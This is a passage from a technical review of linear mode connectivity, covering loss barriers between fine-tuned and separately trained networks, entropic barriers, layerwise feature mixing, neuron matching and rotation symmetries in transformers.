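Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned copies, but they did find barriers between networks trained from random weights, even when both started from the same weights.

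The fine-tuned copies also shared more mistakes and had more similar features. On a standard 0-to-1 measure of feature similarity, two copies fine-tuned on chest X-rays scored 0.82 in an early group of layers, while two networks trained from random weights scored 0.01. The fine-tuned copies were usually much closer together in weight space too. On chest X-rays, however, the distances were fairly similar (200 and 255), yet only the networks trained from random weights had a barrier between them. Distance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the barriers.

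The common-cause objection predicts this pattern, in which networks that started from the same pretrained weights were connected and also behaved alike. Testing whether connectivity adds any information requires comparing pairs of networks with equal amounts of shared training.

All pairs of the BERT copies fine-tuned on MNLI shared the same pretraining but no fine-tuning steps, so the amount of shared training cannot explain why only some pairs had large barriers or why those barriers were related to HANS scores. A chance event early in fine-tuning could still explain both, if it pushed a network towards a particular basin and a particular strategy at the same time.

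One hypothesis is that whether fine-tuned copies of a network share a basin depends on how long pretraining lasted. After long pretraining, one set of features might be clearly the most useful for the new task, so every fine-tuning run would use it. After short pretraining, several sets might be about equally useful, so which one a run uses would depend on chance. Fine-tuning would then be *path-dependent*, meaning that details such as the data order affect which mechanism a network learns.

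The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed. Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable in small image classifiers, but not reliably in BERT. They speculate that the most heavily pretrained BERT checkpoint had overfitted its pretraining data, which made it more fragile.

### Changing a single weight

Kwok and colleagues train both copies of a network on the same data in the same order, so data order can't explain why the copies reach different solutions. For a ResNet-20, changing a single weight in one copy at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier between the finished networks.

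This sensitivity faded quickly. The same small changes had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues made them 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, changes had to be about a tenth the size of the initial weights to produce any barrier.

Reordering the neurons did not reduce the barriers. Networks with larger barriers between them had less similar features in their last layers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions, although a better reordering might still remove some barriers. The images contained no planted cue, so the experiment cannot show whether the copies relied on different cues or used the same ones in slightly different ways.

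The early changes also affected how far apart the networks ended up. In the image classifiers, barriers rose with distance, but in fine-tuned language models barriers and distance were almost unrelated. But Juneja and colleagues found that grouping their BERT copies by distance gave strong clusters that also predicted scores on HANS. They suggest that basins may force networks apart and that the distance itself may determine the strategy. Training history could therefore change distance as well as barriers and behaviour.

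### Movement between clusters during fine-tuning

If early training fixes both the basin and the strategy, networks should rarely change basins later. Juneja and colleagues tested this on QQP, a duplicate-question recognition task, by measuring convexity gaps between their 100 BERT copies at three stages of fine-tuning.

Networks deep inside either cluster moved closer to its centre, but some near the boundary of the heuristic cluster drifted towards the generalizing one. Longer training may therefore help a borderline heuristic network generalize, but it seems to make a network near the centre of a cluster less likely to change strategy. Juneja and colleagues suggest that developers could use this pattern to predict a network's final heuristics early in training.

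The prediction is less certain for strategies than for basins, because the tracking used the gaps themselves and the two QQP clusters differed only slightly on the diagnostic set. Fine-tuning also lasted only three passes through the data, so a central network might leave its basin in a longer run.

### Training the classifier first

Fine-tuning usually starts with a random classifier on top of the pretrained network, so early training steps adjust the pretrained features to suit that random classifier. *Linear probing then full fine-tuning* reduces this problem by training the classifier alone first. It shrank the gaps between Juneja and colleagues' MNLI networks and removed the strong clustering.

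Training only the classifier on frozen pretrained features is a convex problem, so different runs can't get stuck in separate basins. They should therefore begin full fine-tuning from nearly the same place, so the common-cause account would predict the smaller gaps.

The scores on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, however, shifted only slightly. The procedure may have removed the barriers without changing most networks' strategies. But the original small cluster had only 12 of the 100 networks, so even moving all of them to the other strategy would have changed the distribution little. To distinguish these explanations, one could fine-tune each network with and without the procedure, using the same data order, and compare its two HANS scores.

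The results on CoLA, the grammar task, make it less clear that random classifiers cause the barriers. The training code for that task appears to have given every copy the same starting classifier, so only the data order differed. The barriers were still more pronounced with that code, although Juneja and colleagues think its one outlying network may be due to chance.

### Why optimizers stay in one region

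Curved low-loss paths usually lead around a barrier on the straight line, so the barrier alone does not trap a network. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) offer an explanation for why training rarely follows these paths. They found that the loss stays low along the path, but that it rises more steeply on either side of the path near the middle than near the ends.

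Their simplest model has two coordinates. The position along the valley is $y$, the distance from its centre line is $x$, and the loss is

$$V(x,y)=\tfrac12\,g(y)\,x^2,$$

where a larger $g(y)$ means steeper sides. On the centre line, where $x=0$, the loss is zero everywhere, so nothing pushes the network along the valley. But training is noisy, because each step uses only a small batch of examples. Noise of strength $T$ keeps knocking the network off the centre line, and the average value of $x^2$ becomes $T/g(y)$. Away from the centre line the loss does depend on $y$, and its average slope is the same as that of an effective loss

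$$V_{\text{eff}}(y)=\tfrac{T}{2}\ln g(y).$$

The noise pushes the network towards the wider parts of the valley. The paper omits the factor of one half, which affects the strength of this push but not its direction. If the sides are four times as steep in the middle as at the ends, the effective barrier is about $0.69\,T$. Di Carlo and colleagues call this an *entropic barrier*. It disappears without noise and grows with the learning rate or smaller batches.

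To test the idea, they placed image classifiers partway along low-loss paths and continued training, moving the weights back onto the path every 15 steps. The classifiers drifted to the nearest end, even where this slightly raised the loss. As predicted, they drifted faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates. Without the correction, the classifiers left the path. The experiment therefore shows how noise acts along the path, but not that ordinary training would return to the same endpoint.

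Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated the branching experiment. As they moved the split later in training, the loss barrier between siblings faded first, while the rise in steepness between them persisted. Two networks can therefore be linearly connected but lie in regions that training is unlikely to move between. The same effect might keep BERT copies from following the curved paths between word matching and better strategies, but Di Carlo and colleagues studied only image classifiers.

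### Random seeds and the rules that language models learn

Experiments on language models show that chance can strongly affect which strategy a model learns. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) revisited the question-forming task, in which two rules fit the training questions, using 80 random seeds for each setting.

In one setting, 90% of the training sentences had structures that favour the correct rule. Most six-layer models scored 100% on questions where the rules disagree, but some scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. The seed therefore determined which rule a model followed only when the model was large enough to follow one reliably.

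Chance also affected models that shared almost all their pretrained weights. Zhao and colleagues randomized the final attention layer and output layer of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, then resumed training 80 times on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some models never learned to answer in the required format and scored near 0%, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. A model three times as large, trained on the same mixture, consistently scored around 25% or higher.

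*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) suggests that networks can still come to behave alike without any shared training. It compares the next-word predictions of language models throughout pretraining. After an early period of agreement, models with different seeds diverged sharply. Larger models later became more similar again, but smaller ones did not. However, models that agree on ordinary text can still follow different rules, as the BERT copies did on MNLI.

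### Separating shared history from shared mechanism

To find out whether barriers track training history or mechanism, an experiment must vary the two independently. The question-forming models are suitable because most of the larger ones clearly follow one rule or the other. The table shows what each account predicts, assuming that neuron matching works well for models trained separately.

| Pair of models | If barriers track history | If barriers track mechanism |
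|---|---|---|
| Shared early training, same rule | Low | Low |
| Shared early training, different rules | Low | High |
| Separate training, same rule | High | Low |
| Separate training, different rules | High | High |

The two accounts differ only in the middle rows. To fill the second row, researchers could copy models at many points in training, finish training the copies with different data orders, and look for pairs from the same checkpoint that end up with different rules. They should compare these only with same-rule pairs copied at the same step, so that both kinds of pair have the same amount of shared training.

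If late siblings always follow the same rule, fine-tuning one of them on questions that contradict its rule would create a pair that follows different rules. Fine-tuning would also move its weights, so the experiment would need a control sibling whose weights are moved equally far by fine-tuning on questions that fit both rules. If a barrier appeared only when the rule changed, that would be good evidence that mechanism affects connectivity beyond the effects of history and distance.

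The third row requires models with no shared training. Lubana and colleagues' 512-neuron experiment provides one example, two $K=4$ networks that became connected once their neurons were reordered. Shared history cannot explain that connection. In larger models, a barrier that remains after reordering might only mean that neuron matching failed. Siblings largely avoid this problem because their neurons usually keep the order they had at the split.

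## What happens to each layer's features along the line

A loss barrier depends only on a network's final outputs, so good answers from the midpoint between two connected networks don't show whether its hidden neurons respond to an image much as the original networks' neurons do. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* examined the hidden layers of connected image classifiers and found that mixing two networks' weights also mixes their features in nearly the same proportions.

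### Layerwise linear feature connectivity

A layer's features are the values that its neurons output for a given input. Write $f^{(\ell)}(\theta)$ for the features of layer $\ell$ in the network with weights $\theta$. Two networks have *layerwise linear feature connectivity* on a dataset if, for every layer and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, some positive number $c$ satisfies

$$c\,f^{(\ell)}(\theta_\alpha)=\alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B).$$

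The left side contains the features of the network with mixed weights, and the right side is a mixture of the two networks' features. The scale factor $c$ may differ between layers and between points on the line but must be the same for all neurons in a layer.

For example, in a layer of two neurons with input $x=1$, each neuron outputs its incoming weight. Network A's neurons output 4 and 2, and network B's output 2 and 4. The midpoint network has incoming weights of 3 and 3, so its features are exactly the average of A's and B's, and $c=1$.

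We now add a second layer of two neurons. In A, both copy the first neuron of the layer below, and in B, both copy the second, so the second-layer features are 4 and 4 in both networks. In the midpoint network, each second-layer neuron puts a weight of 0.5 on each neuron below, so it outputs $0.5\times3+0.5\times3=3$. The midpoint features, 3 and 3, are proportional to 4 and 4, so the property holds with $c=4/3$.

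The property fails for the two networks that compute $|x|$ with their neurons in opposite orders. At $x=1$, one network's features are 1 and 0 and the other's are 0 and 1, so both features average to 0.5. The midpoint network's features are both 0, and no scale factor can turn 0 into 0.5.

### Why this is stronger than a low barrier

Suppose the property holds at the output layer with $c=1$, and the loss is a convex function of the outputs, as the usual classification loss is. The loss of the mixed outputs is then at most the same mixture of the two losses:

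$$L(\theta_\alpha)\le\alpha L(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B).$$

The right side is the straight-line reference in the definition of the loss barrier, so the barrier is zero.

If $c$ is not 1, the loss can still rise, because it depends on how large the outputs are, but the scale factor does not affect which class scores highest. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* uses this to prove that if A and B each have an error rate of at most $\epsilon$, every network on the line has an error rate of at most $2\epsilon$. When A and B both give the correct class the highest score, every mixture of their scores does too, so the interpolated network can be wrong only where A or B is wrong. This guarantee is useful for accurate networks, but if A and B are each wrong 30% of the time, it allows an error rate of 60%.

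*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) likewise treats approximate mixing of the hidden features as a natural sufficient condition for low loss. The pair of neurons with cancelling outputs shows that this condition isn't necessary. If each neuron's summed input is 1 in A and −1 in B, its output averages 0.5 across the two networks but is 0 at the midpoint. If all the other neurons mix perfectly, the barrier is zero even though the property fails in the hidden layer.

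Even the final outputs can change along a line where the loss stays low. Lanzillotta and Hofmann therefore measure the loss separately from how far the outputs depart from a straight line.

### Two conditions that produce the property

*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* derives the property from two conditions. $W_A$ denotes the weights of one layer in network A, $H_A$ the features entering that layer, and $\tilde H_A$ the sums its neurons compute before applying ReLU. The subscript $B$ marks the same quantities in network B.

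*Weak additivity* means that applying ReLU to a mixture of the sums gives the same result as mixing the outputs:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha\tilde H_A+(1-\alpha)\tilde H_B)=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\tilde H_A)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\tilde H_B).$$

As in Lubana and colleagues' one-hidden-layer network, this holds if no neuron's sum changes sign between the two networks.

Deeper networks also need *commutativity*, which means that exchanging the features entering the two layers does not change the total:

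$$W_AH_A+W_BH_B=W_AH_B+W_BH_A.$$

Moving everything to one side gives $(W_A-W_B)(H_A-H_B)=0$.

The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. Both networks receive the same input, so the property holds before the first layer. Now suppose that the features entering some layer mix exactly. The interpolated network multiplies these mixed features by mixed weights, and expanding the product gives

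$$W_\alpha H_\alpha=\alpha W_AH_A+(1-\alpha)W_BH_B-\alpha(1-\alpha)(W_A-W_B)(H_A-H_B).$$

Commutativity makes the last term zero. Any constants the layer adds to its sums (biases) mix in the same proportions, so the interpolated network's sums are the same mixture of A's and B's sums. Weak additivity ensures that ReLU preserves this mixture, so the features entering the next layer are exactly that mixture of A's and B's features. Repeating the argument for each layer extends the result to the output, with $c=1$ throughout.

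The last term also explains the shortfall in the two-neuron example. For each second-layer neuron, the weights differ by $(1,-1)$ and the incoming features by $(2,-2)$, so their dot product is 4. At the midpoint, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ reaches its largest value, 1/4, so the term reduces the output by 1, from 4 to 3.

Trained networks meet the two conditions only approximately. The paper attributes the need for a scale factor $c$ to small errors that build up from layer to layer, and reports that $c$ was close to 1 in most cases.

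### Tests on branched and aligned networks

The paper's experiments used two kinds of connected pairs of image classifiers. Branched pairs were copies of one partly trained network, while aligned pairs were separately trained networks whose neurons had been matched.

| Network | Images | Point of branching | Method of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Start of training | Similar weights, similar activations, or an order learned from the loss |
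| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | CIFAR-10 | Not tested | Same three methods |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 5 of 160 passes through the data | Not tested |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 5 of 160 passes | Similar weights, in a version 32 times wider |
| ResNet-50 | Tiny-ImageNet | 14 of 90 passes | Not tested |

For each test image and layer, the paper measured the cosine similarity between the interpolated network's features and the mixture of A's and B's features. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions. At $\alpha$ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, it was close to 1 in nearly all layers, for both branched and aligned pairs.

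The similarity between A's and B's features was clearly below 1, so their already having the same features does not explain the match. The match at the midpoint was much weaker for separately trained networks that had not been aligned and so had a barrier between them.

These comparisons use pairs with almost no barrier and pairs with a large one, so they show that the property occurs with a low barrier in these networks, but not how quickly it breaks down as the barrier grows. The paper did not test aligned VGG networks because alignment failed to connect them.

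The two conditions also held approximately. The two sides of the commutativity equation were much closer to each other than A's and B's weights or features were, and much closer than the two sides were in unconnected pairs.

The paper also tests networks made by joining the early layers of one branched network directly to the later layers of its sibling, without training anything to translate between them. The table shows error rates for joins at different depths.

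| Network | Original networks | Joined networks |
|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, MNIST | 1.77% and 1.90% | 1.92% to 2.69% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.87% and 7.10% | 6.88% to 11.84% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.58% and 8.69% | 8.99% to 13.35% |

Many of the joined networks perform much like the originals, which is how the paper describes them in general, but at the worst joins VGG-16 made about 70% more errors and ResNet-20 about 55% more. The siblings' features are therefore similar but not fully interchangeable. Commutativity only requires A's and B's weights to respond in the same way to the *difference* between the two sets of features, so it can hold without full interchangeability.

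### Why reordering neurons helps

Commutativity may explain why permutation alignment can remove barriers. The product $(W_A-W_B)(H_A-H_B)$ is zero if either factor is zero. Matching neurons by their weights shrinks the first factor, and matching them by their activations shrinks the second. In the two-neuron example, swapping B's first-layer neurons makes both factors zero, because the two networks are identical apart from the order of their neurons.

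The product can be zero even if neither factor is, as long as the difference in weights maps the difference in features to zero. Searching directly for the order that minimizes the product would allow for this, but *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* shows that the search includes a problem for which no efficient general method is known.

The paper suggests that trained networks make the task easier because their weight matrices are approximately *low-rank*, meaning that a layer responds to only a few independent combinations of its inputs. The matched features then need to agree only on those combinations. Networks that are narrow or early in training are further from low-rank, and Ainsworth and colleagues had found that alignment can fail in both cases.

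### Wide networks that connect without reordering

To explain why very wide networks can be averaged without reordering, *Do We Really Need Permutations?* proposes a different rule for their features. The paper calls this rule *layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity*:

$$f^{(\ell)}(\theta_\alpha)=\alpha^{\ell}f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)^{\ell}f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B).$$

The coefficients on the two networks' features shrink with every layer. Suppose A uses only the first of two hidden neurons and B uses only the second. On some input, the neuron in use outputs 4 in each network, and the next layer copies it. Averaging the networks halves each neuron's incoming weight, so the midpoint network's features are 2 and 2. It also halves each outgoing weight, so the midpoint network's output is $0.5\times2+0.5\times2=2$. This is a quarter of A's output plus a quarter of B's, as the formula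 gives for $\ell=2$.

For networks without biases, the rule follows from weak additivity and *reciprocal orthogonality*, which means that each network's weights give zero when applied to the other's features ($W_AH_B=0$ and $W_BH_A=0$). Only the terms $W_AH_A$ and $W_BH_B$ remain at each layer, and each is multiplied by another factor of $\alpha$ or $1-\alpha$.

Under commutativity, by contrast, the cross terms $W_AH_B$ and $W_BH_A$ have the same sum as the networks' own terms. Both conditions can hold at once only if that sum is zero, so the two explanations describe very different pairs of networks. Under reciprocal orthogonality, the networks occupy separate parts of the same set of weights and need not have anything in common.

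Weak additivity also has a different cause in the wide networks. In branched networks, each neuron tends to be in the same state in both copies. In the wide networks, most neurons barely respond to any input, and the few that respond strongly in one network are mostly different from those in the other. High dimension also helps, since applying ReLU before or after adding two long lists of independent random numbers gives results with a cosine similarity of about 0.93. The similarity in the wide networks was even higher.

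The experiments used fully connected networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on small images. As width increased, each network's weights responded less to the other network's features, and the midpoint network's features became more similar to the average of the two networks' features. The merged networks remained accurate even after a random reordering of the neurons.

Width alone was not enough. Most of the paper's networks were trained with strong weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero and encourages low-rank matrices. When weight decay was reduced from 0.003 to 0.0001 in VGG-11 and ResNet-20, both conditions failed and large barriers appeared.

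The similarity measurements cover only the midpoint, so they do not distinguish this rule from layerwise linear feature connectivity. At the midpoint, both rules give the two networks equal weight and differ only in overall size, which the scale factor $c$ absorbs. The rules are easy to distinguish at $\alpha=0.25$, where linear mixing gives B three times as much weight as A in every layer, while the exponential rule gives B 27 times as much by the third layer.

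The paper instead argues that the linear property is unlikely because commutativity fails badly without reordering. That argument is incomplete, since commutativity is sufficient for the property but not necessary. The direct measurements of reciprocal orthogonality are better evidence for the exponential rule. If they also hold away from the midpoint, the linear property fails in these networks even though accuracy stays high along the whole line.

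### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks on the same input. It is usually more accurate than one network, but it has to run each network separately. If features mix in the same proportions as weights, a single merged network should make the same predictions as an ensemble that mixes the networks' outputs in those proportions.

Under the exponential rule, a merged network is also an ensemble, but with different proportions. With $L$ layers, A's share is $\alpha^L/(\alpha^L+(1-\alpha)^L)$, which is one half at the midpoint. With ten layers and $\alpha=0.6$, it is about 98%, so the merged network gives almost the same answers as A.

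The merged outputs are also too small. In a ten-layer network without rescaling, the midpoint's outputs would be 1/512 of the average of A's and B's. The predicted classes would be the same, but the network's confidence in them would be far too low. In many image classifiers, normalization layers compensate for the shrinking features. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* still had to rescale the final outputs to bring the loss barrier close to zero. Without this step, wide networks could be connected in accuracy but not in loss.

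Kiss and colleagues directly compared weight mixing with output averaging. They trained 100 copies of a ResNet-20 at 16 times the usual width and aligned them in 50 pairs. They used part of the test images to choose the best proportions for each method and measured accuracy on the rest.

| Method | After 60 passes through the data | After 250 passes |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 89.99% | 94.96% |
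| Mixed weights | 91.27% | 95.16% |
| Averaged outputs | 92.37% | 95.79% |
| Mixed weights, then averaged outputs | 92.61% | 95.85% |

If these pairs had exact layerwise linear feature connectivity, mixing their weights would be as accurate as averaging their outputs. For fully trained networks, mixing weights gave only about a quarter of the improvement that averaging outputs gave. The features may still mix well on most images, because a small error changes the prediction only when two classes have almost the same score, and those are the images on which an ensemble helps.

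Kiss and colleagues also compared the directions in which the two methods move the outputs away from A's, and found that they were very different near A. This is weaker evidence against the property than the accuracy gap, because merging mostly multiplied A's outputs by a constant. The scale factor $c$ allows for this rescaling, which changes the direction of movement without changing any predictions.

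The merged network's individual predictions also do not look like an ensemble's. Out of 10,000 test images, the merged network at the accuracy peak near A correctly classified about 60 that A had misclassified. B was right on about 41 of these 60, and an unrelated third network was right on about 39. If the gain came from adding B's answers to A's, B should have outperformed the third network by more.

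Moving the same distance from A in a random direction brought no improvement, so B's weights do matter. Kiss and colleagues suggest that moving towards another trained network sharpens A's own decisions.

They conclude that mixing weights adds something that averaging outputs does not, because combining the two gave the highest accuracy. The combination beat output averaging alone by only 0.06 percentage points after full training, and by 0.24 points earlier in training. Some advantage is unsurprising, because the combined method includes output averaging as a special case and has one more setting to adjust.

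### Transformers

The original tests used no transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended them to vision transformers and the language model T5. It also compared networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on different tasks. The features still mixed in the same proportions as the weights, with a scale factor close to 1.

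Zhou and colleagues present this as a case in which the features are linearly connected but the losses are not. Their definition of linear mode connectivity requires both networks to have about the same loss on the same data, and a network fine-tuned on one task may do badly on another. There is no conflict if the loss barrier is measured relative to the straight line between the two endpoint losses. That barrier is zero whenever the interpolated network's outputs are exactly the weighted average of the endpoints' outputs, even if the endpoint losses are very different.

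Another experiment tested whether averaging the features of two networks fine-tuned on different tasks preserves the information needed for both. The averaged features replaced those at the ninth block of a pretrained vision transformer, which then performed well on both tasks. When the replacement features came from only one fine-tuned network, the transformer performed well on only one task.

In a ResNet-18, longer pretraining made the features change more linearly along the line between two fine-tuned networks, while the length of fine-tuning and the similarity of the two tasks made little difference. This fits the earlier evidence that shared training produces linear connectivity. The paper's theory links this linearity to flat regions of the loss landscape and short distances between the networks' weights. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so some fine-tuned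 networks may show it mainly because fine-tuning moved their weights so little.

That explanation does not work for transformers pretrained separately. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, aligned such networks by rotating their features as well as reordering their parts. This lowered the barrier, measured against the average of the endpoint losses, from 6.57 to 0.82 for a medium-sized vision transformer and from 6.28 to 0.18 for a language model with 160 million weights. If the two vision transformers have similar losses, the remaining barrier of 0.82 means their outputs cannot mix exactly with $c=1$.

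The language models are a better place to look for a low barrier without matching features, because Li and Shen adjust the rotations to reduce the loss along the line, which does not directly require each layer's features to mix. One alignment method in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* also learned from the loss, and the features still mixed, but those networks had only three hidden layers. Comparing the features of Li and Shen's merged language models with those of the originals would show whether features also mix in deep transformers.

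## When networks with the same mechanism are separated by a barrier

According to Conjecture 1, networks that share a mechanism have only a low barrier between them, not counting barriers that a symmetry of the network can remove. Networks with one or two hidden neurons show why this exception is needed. In larger networks, the exception makes it hard to tell whether a remaining barrier reflects a real difference in mechanism or a failure to find the right symmetry.

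### Identical functions with a barrier between them

A network with two hidden neurons can return its input unchanged, because

$$x=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

One neuron has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, and the other has an incoming and an outgoing weight of −1. Swapping the neurons gives another network with the same output for every input. On the line between the two, every weight is either $s$ or $-s$, where $s=2\alpha-1$, so the output is

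$$s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(sx)-s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-sx)=s^2x.$$

A quarter of the way along the line, the output has shrunk to $x/4$. At the midpoint, $s=0$ and the network outputs 0 for every input.

Rescaling a single neuron has a similar effect. Averaging weights of 9 and 1/9 with weights of 1 and 1 gives 5 and 5/9, so the midpoint network multiplies positive inputs by 25/9, or about 2.78. Reordering cannot help, because there is only one neuron, but undoing the rescaling makes the two networks identical.

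The networks in each pair share a strategy, their invariances and, on any reasonable reading, an algorithm. So a low barrier is not necessary for a shared mechanism in any of the three senses if we don't allow for reordering and rescaling.

### How rescaling creates barriers of any height

Zhao and colleagues extend the one-neuron example to deep networks. They start with a network that fits its training data perfectly, multiply the weights of the second-to-last layer by $m$, and divide those of the last layer by $m$. With ReLU, this leaves the output unchanged. If the loss is the squared error, its value at the midpoint between the original and rescaled networks is

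$$\left(1-\frac{(1+m)(1+1/m)}{4}\right)^2\|Y\|^2,$$

where $\|Y\|^2$ is the loss of a network that always outputs 0. The midpoint loss is about 3.2 times this value for $m=9$ and about 600 times for $m=100$, and it has no upper limit. The proof requires only that a perfect solution exists, that the labels are not all zero, and that the activation function before the last layer passes on a change of scale, as ReLU does.

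Reordering the units in the last hidden layer does not generally remove this barrier. For large $m$, the midpoint output contains a term about $m/4$ times what the original last layer would output if its inputs were reordered. This term grows without limit as $m$ increases unless the reordered inputs cancel for every training example, so Zhao and colleagues assume that no order makes them do so. Their result does not cover reordering earlier layers. Undoing the rescaling would remove the barrier.

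Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such extreme pairs. Weight decay, for example, penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is about 81 for weights of 9 and 1/9 but 2 for weights of 1 and 1. Zhao and colleagues also prove that if the weights of rescaled copies are bounded, the barrier between them is bounded too. That bound isn't necessarily low, however, so moderate differences in scale could still produce noticeable barriers.

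### The same tests in different layers

Reordering also fails for a pair of networks that Ainsworth and colleagues built by hand. The inputs are points in a square with coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1, and a point is positive if $x_1<0$ and $x_2>0$. Both networks have two hidden layers of two neurons, and within the square both compute

$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2),$$

which is 0 for positive points and below 0 for the others. Network A tests $x_2$ in its first hidden layer and $x_1$ in its second, while network B does the tests in the opposite order. If we average the networks as written, all the weights on the inputs cancel. The midpoint network gives the same negative answer everywhere, so it is wrong on the positive quarter of the square. Each hidden layer has two possible orders, making four combinations, and none of them removes the barrier.

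The two networks agree on every point in the square, so they share a strategy and respond identically to any input change that stays inside the square. Whether they also share an algorithm depends on whether the order of two independent tests matters. If reordering neurons is the only change allowed to either network, this pair is a counterexample to the claim that a low barrier is necessary for shared invariances.

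One could save the claim by also allowing tests to move between layers. Ainsworth and colleagues instead stress that ordinary training did not produce these networks. They conclude that the connectivity seen in practice depends on how training selects solutions and is not guaranteed by the architecture. Lubana and colleagues similarly restrict Conjecture 1 to trained networks, which protects it only if training never produces such pairs.

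### Matching neurons

Ainsworth and colleagues chose the neuron order for trained networks by matching activations, matching weights, or learning an order that lowers the midpoint network's loss. Activation matching can find the best pairing for each layer exactly and quickly, because each layer's pairing is independent of the others.

Weight matching needs no examples, but reordering the units in one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, so the layers can't be matched independently. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best overall ordering is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, so no efficient general method is known. Their algorithm goes through the layers in random sequence, finds the best ordering of each layer's units while keeping the other layers fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. This takes about half a minute for a ResNet-50,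 but the result may not be the best overall ordering.

Learning the order from the loss gave the best results but took far more computation.

All three methods removed the barrier between networks with three hidden layers trained on handwritten digits. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it in wide versions but not at the standard width. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. The original barriers were therefore wholly or largely due to neuron order, so they were poor evidence that the networks used different mechanisms.

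### Restoring the variance of activations

Some barriers remain even after good matching because the interpolated network's neurons respond too weakly. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, call this *variance collapse*. A neuron's variance measures how much its value changes from one input to another. If two matched neurons have the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$, their average has a variance of

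$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

times the original. Matched neurons typically had a correlation of about 0.4, which gives 0.7, a loss of 30%. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the loss tends to build up with depth. If every layer lost 30%, less than 3% of the variance would remain after ten layers. In a 35-layer network, Jordan and colleagues found that almost none remained by the end, so the last layers produced nearly the same values for every image.

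The correction measures each neuron's mean and standard deviation in the two original networks. It then rescales and shifts the corresponding neuron in the interpolated network so that its mean and standard deviation mix the originals' values in the same proportion as the weights. About 5,000 training examples are enough to measure these statistics.

For matched ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the midpoint's accuracy from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for the original networks. For matched ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, it reduced the barrier from 76 to 20 percentage points of accuracy. Ainsworth and colleagues' ImageNet result also depended on a similar correction, in which they recalculated the network's normalization statistics after interpolation.

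The choice of normalization layer can therefore determine whether matched networks appear to be connected. Before correction, the midpoint of two wide ResNet-20 networks was 90.3% accurate with layer normalization and 32.3% accurate with the more common batch normalization. Correction raised these accuracies to 93.2% and 94.4%, respectively, so the original difference of almost 60 percentage points came mostly from how the networks handle scale. Jordan and colleagues suggest that layer normalization prevents much of the collapse because it rescales activations whenever the network runs, whereas batch normalization uses fixed statistics after training.

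But unlike reordering neurons, which is a symmetry, this correction changes the interpolated network's function. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected networks are no longer strictly on the line between the matched endpoints. At a correlation of 0.4, the paired neurons also respond quite differently. The collapse could reflect a real difference between the networks' features, a poor pairing, or both.

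### Rotations in transformers

Transformers have many more symmetries than simple networks. Each layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Rotating this list replaces its entries with new combinations that preserve its length as a vector. If we rotate the weights of every layer to match, the network's function does not change, because the only nonlinear step on this path is a normalization that depends on that length. Reordering the entries is a special case, and there are infinitely many other rotations.

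*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) defines four classes of symmetry. Three of them are reordering, rotation, and splitting a ReLU neuron or an attention head into weighted shares that add up to the original. The fourth and broadest class allows any invertible change to one matrix that a neighbouring matrix can undo. This class applies inside attention heads, where only the products of certain matrices affect the output, so Theus and colleagues compare those products directly.

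They trained small six-layer transformers from different random starting weights and aligned them in several ways. Weight matching chose a rotation as well as an order for the neurons and heads. Learned matching started from that result and adjusted it to reduce the loss near the midpoint. The table shows the loss barriers that remained after alignment, measured on test data.

| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
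|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Rotations were necessary to remove the barriers between the vision transformers completely, at least with these search methods. On CIFAR-10, a change that included rotations and preserved the function of both networks reduced the barrier to zero, while activation matching alone left a barrier of 1.27. A researcher who tried only activation matching might have concluded that the networks used different mechanisms.

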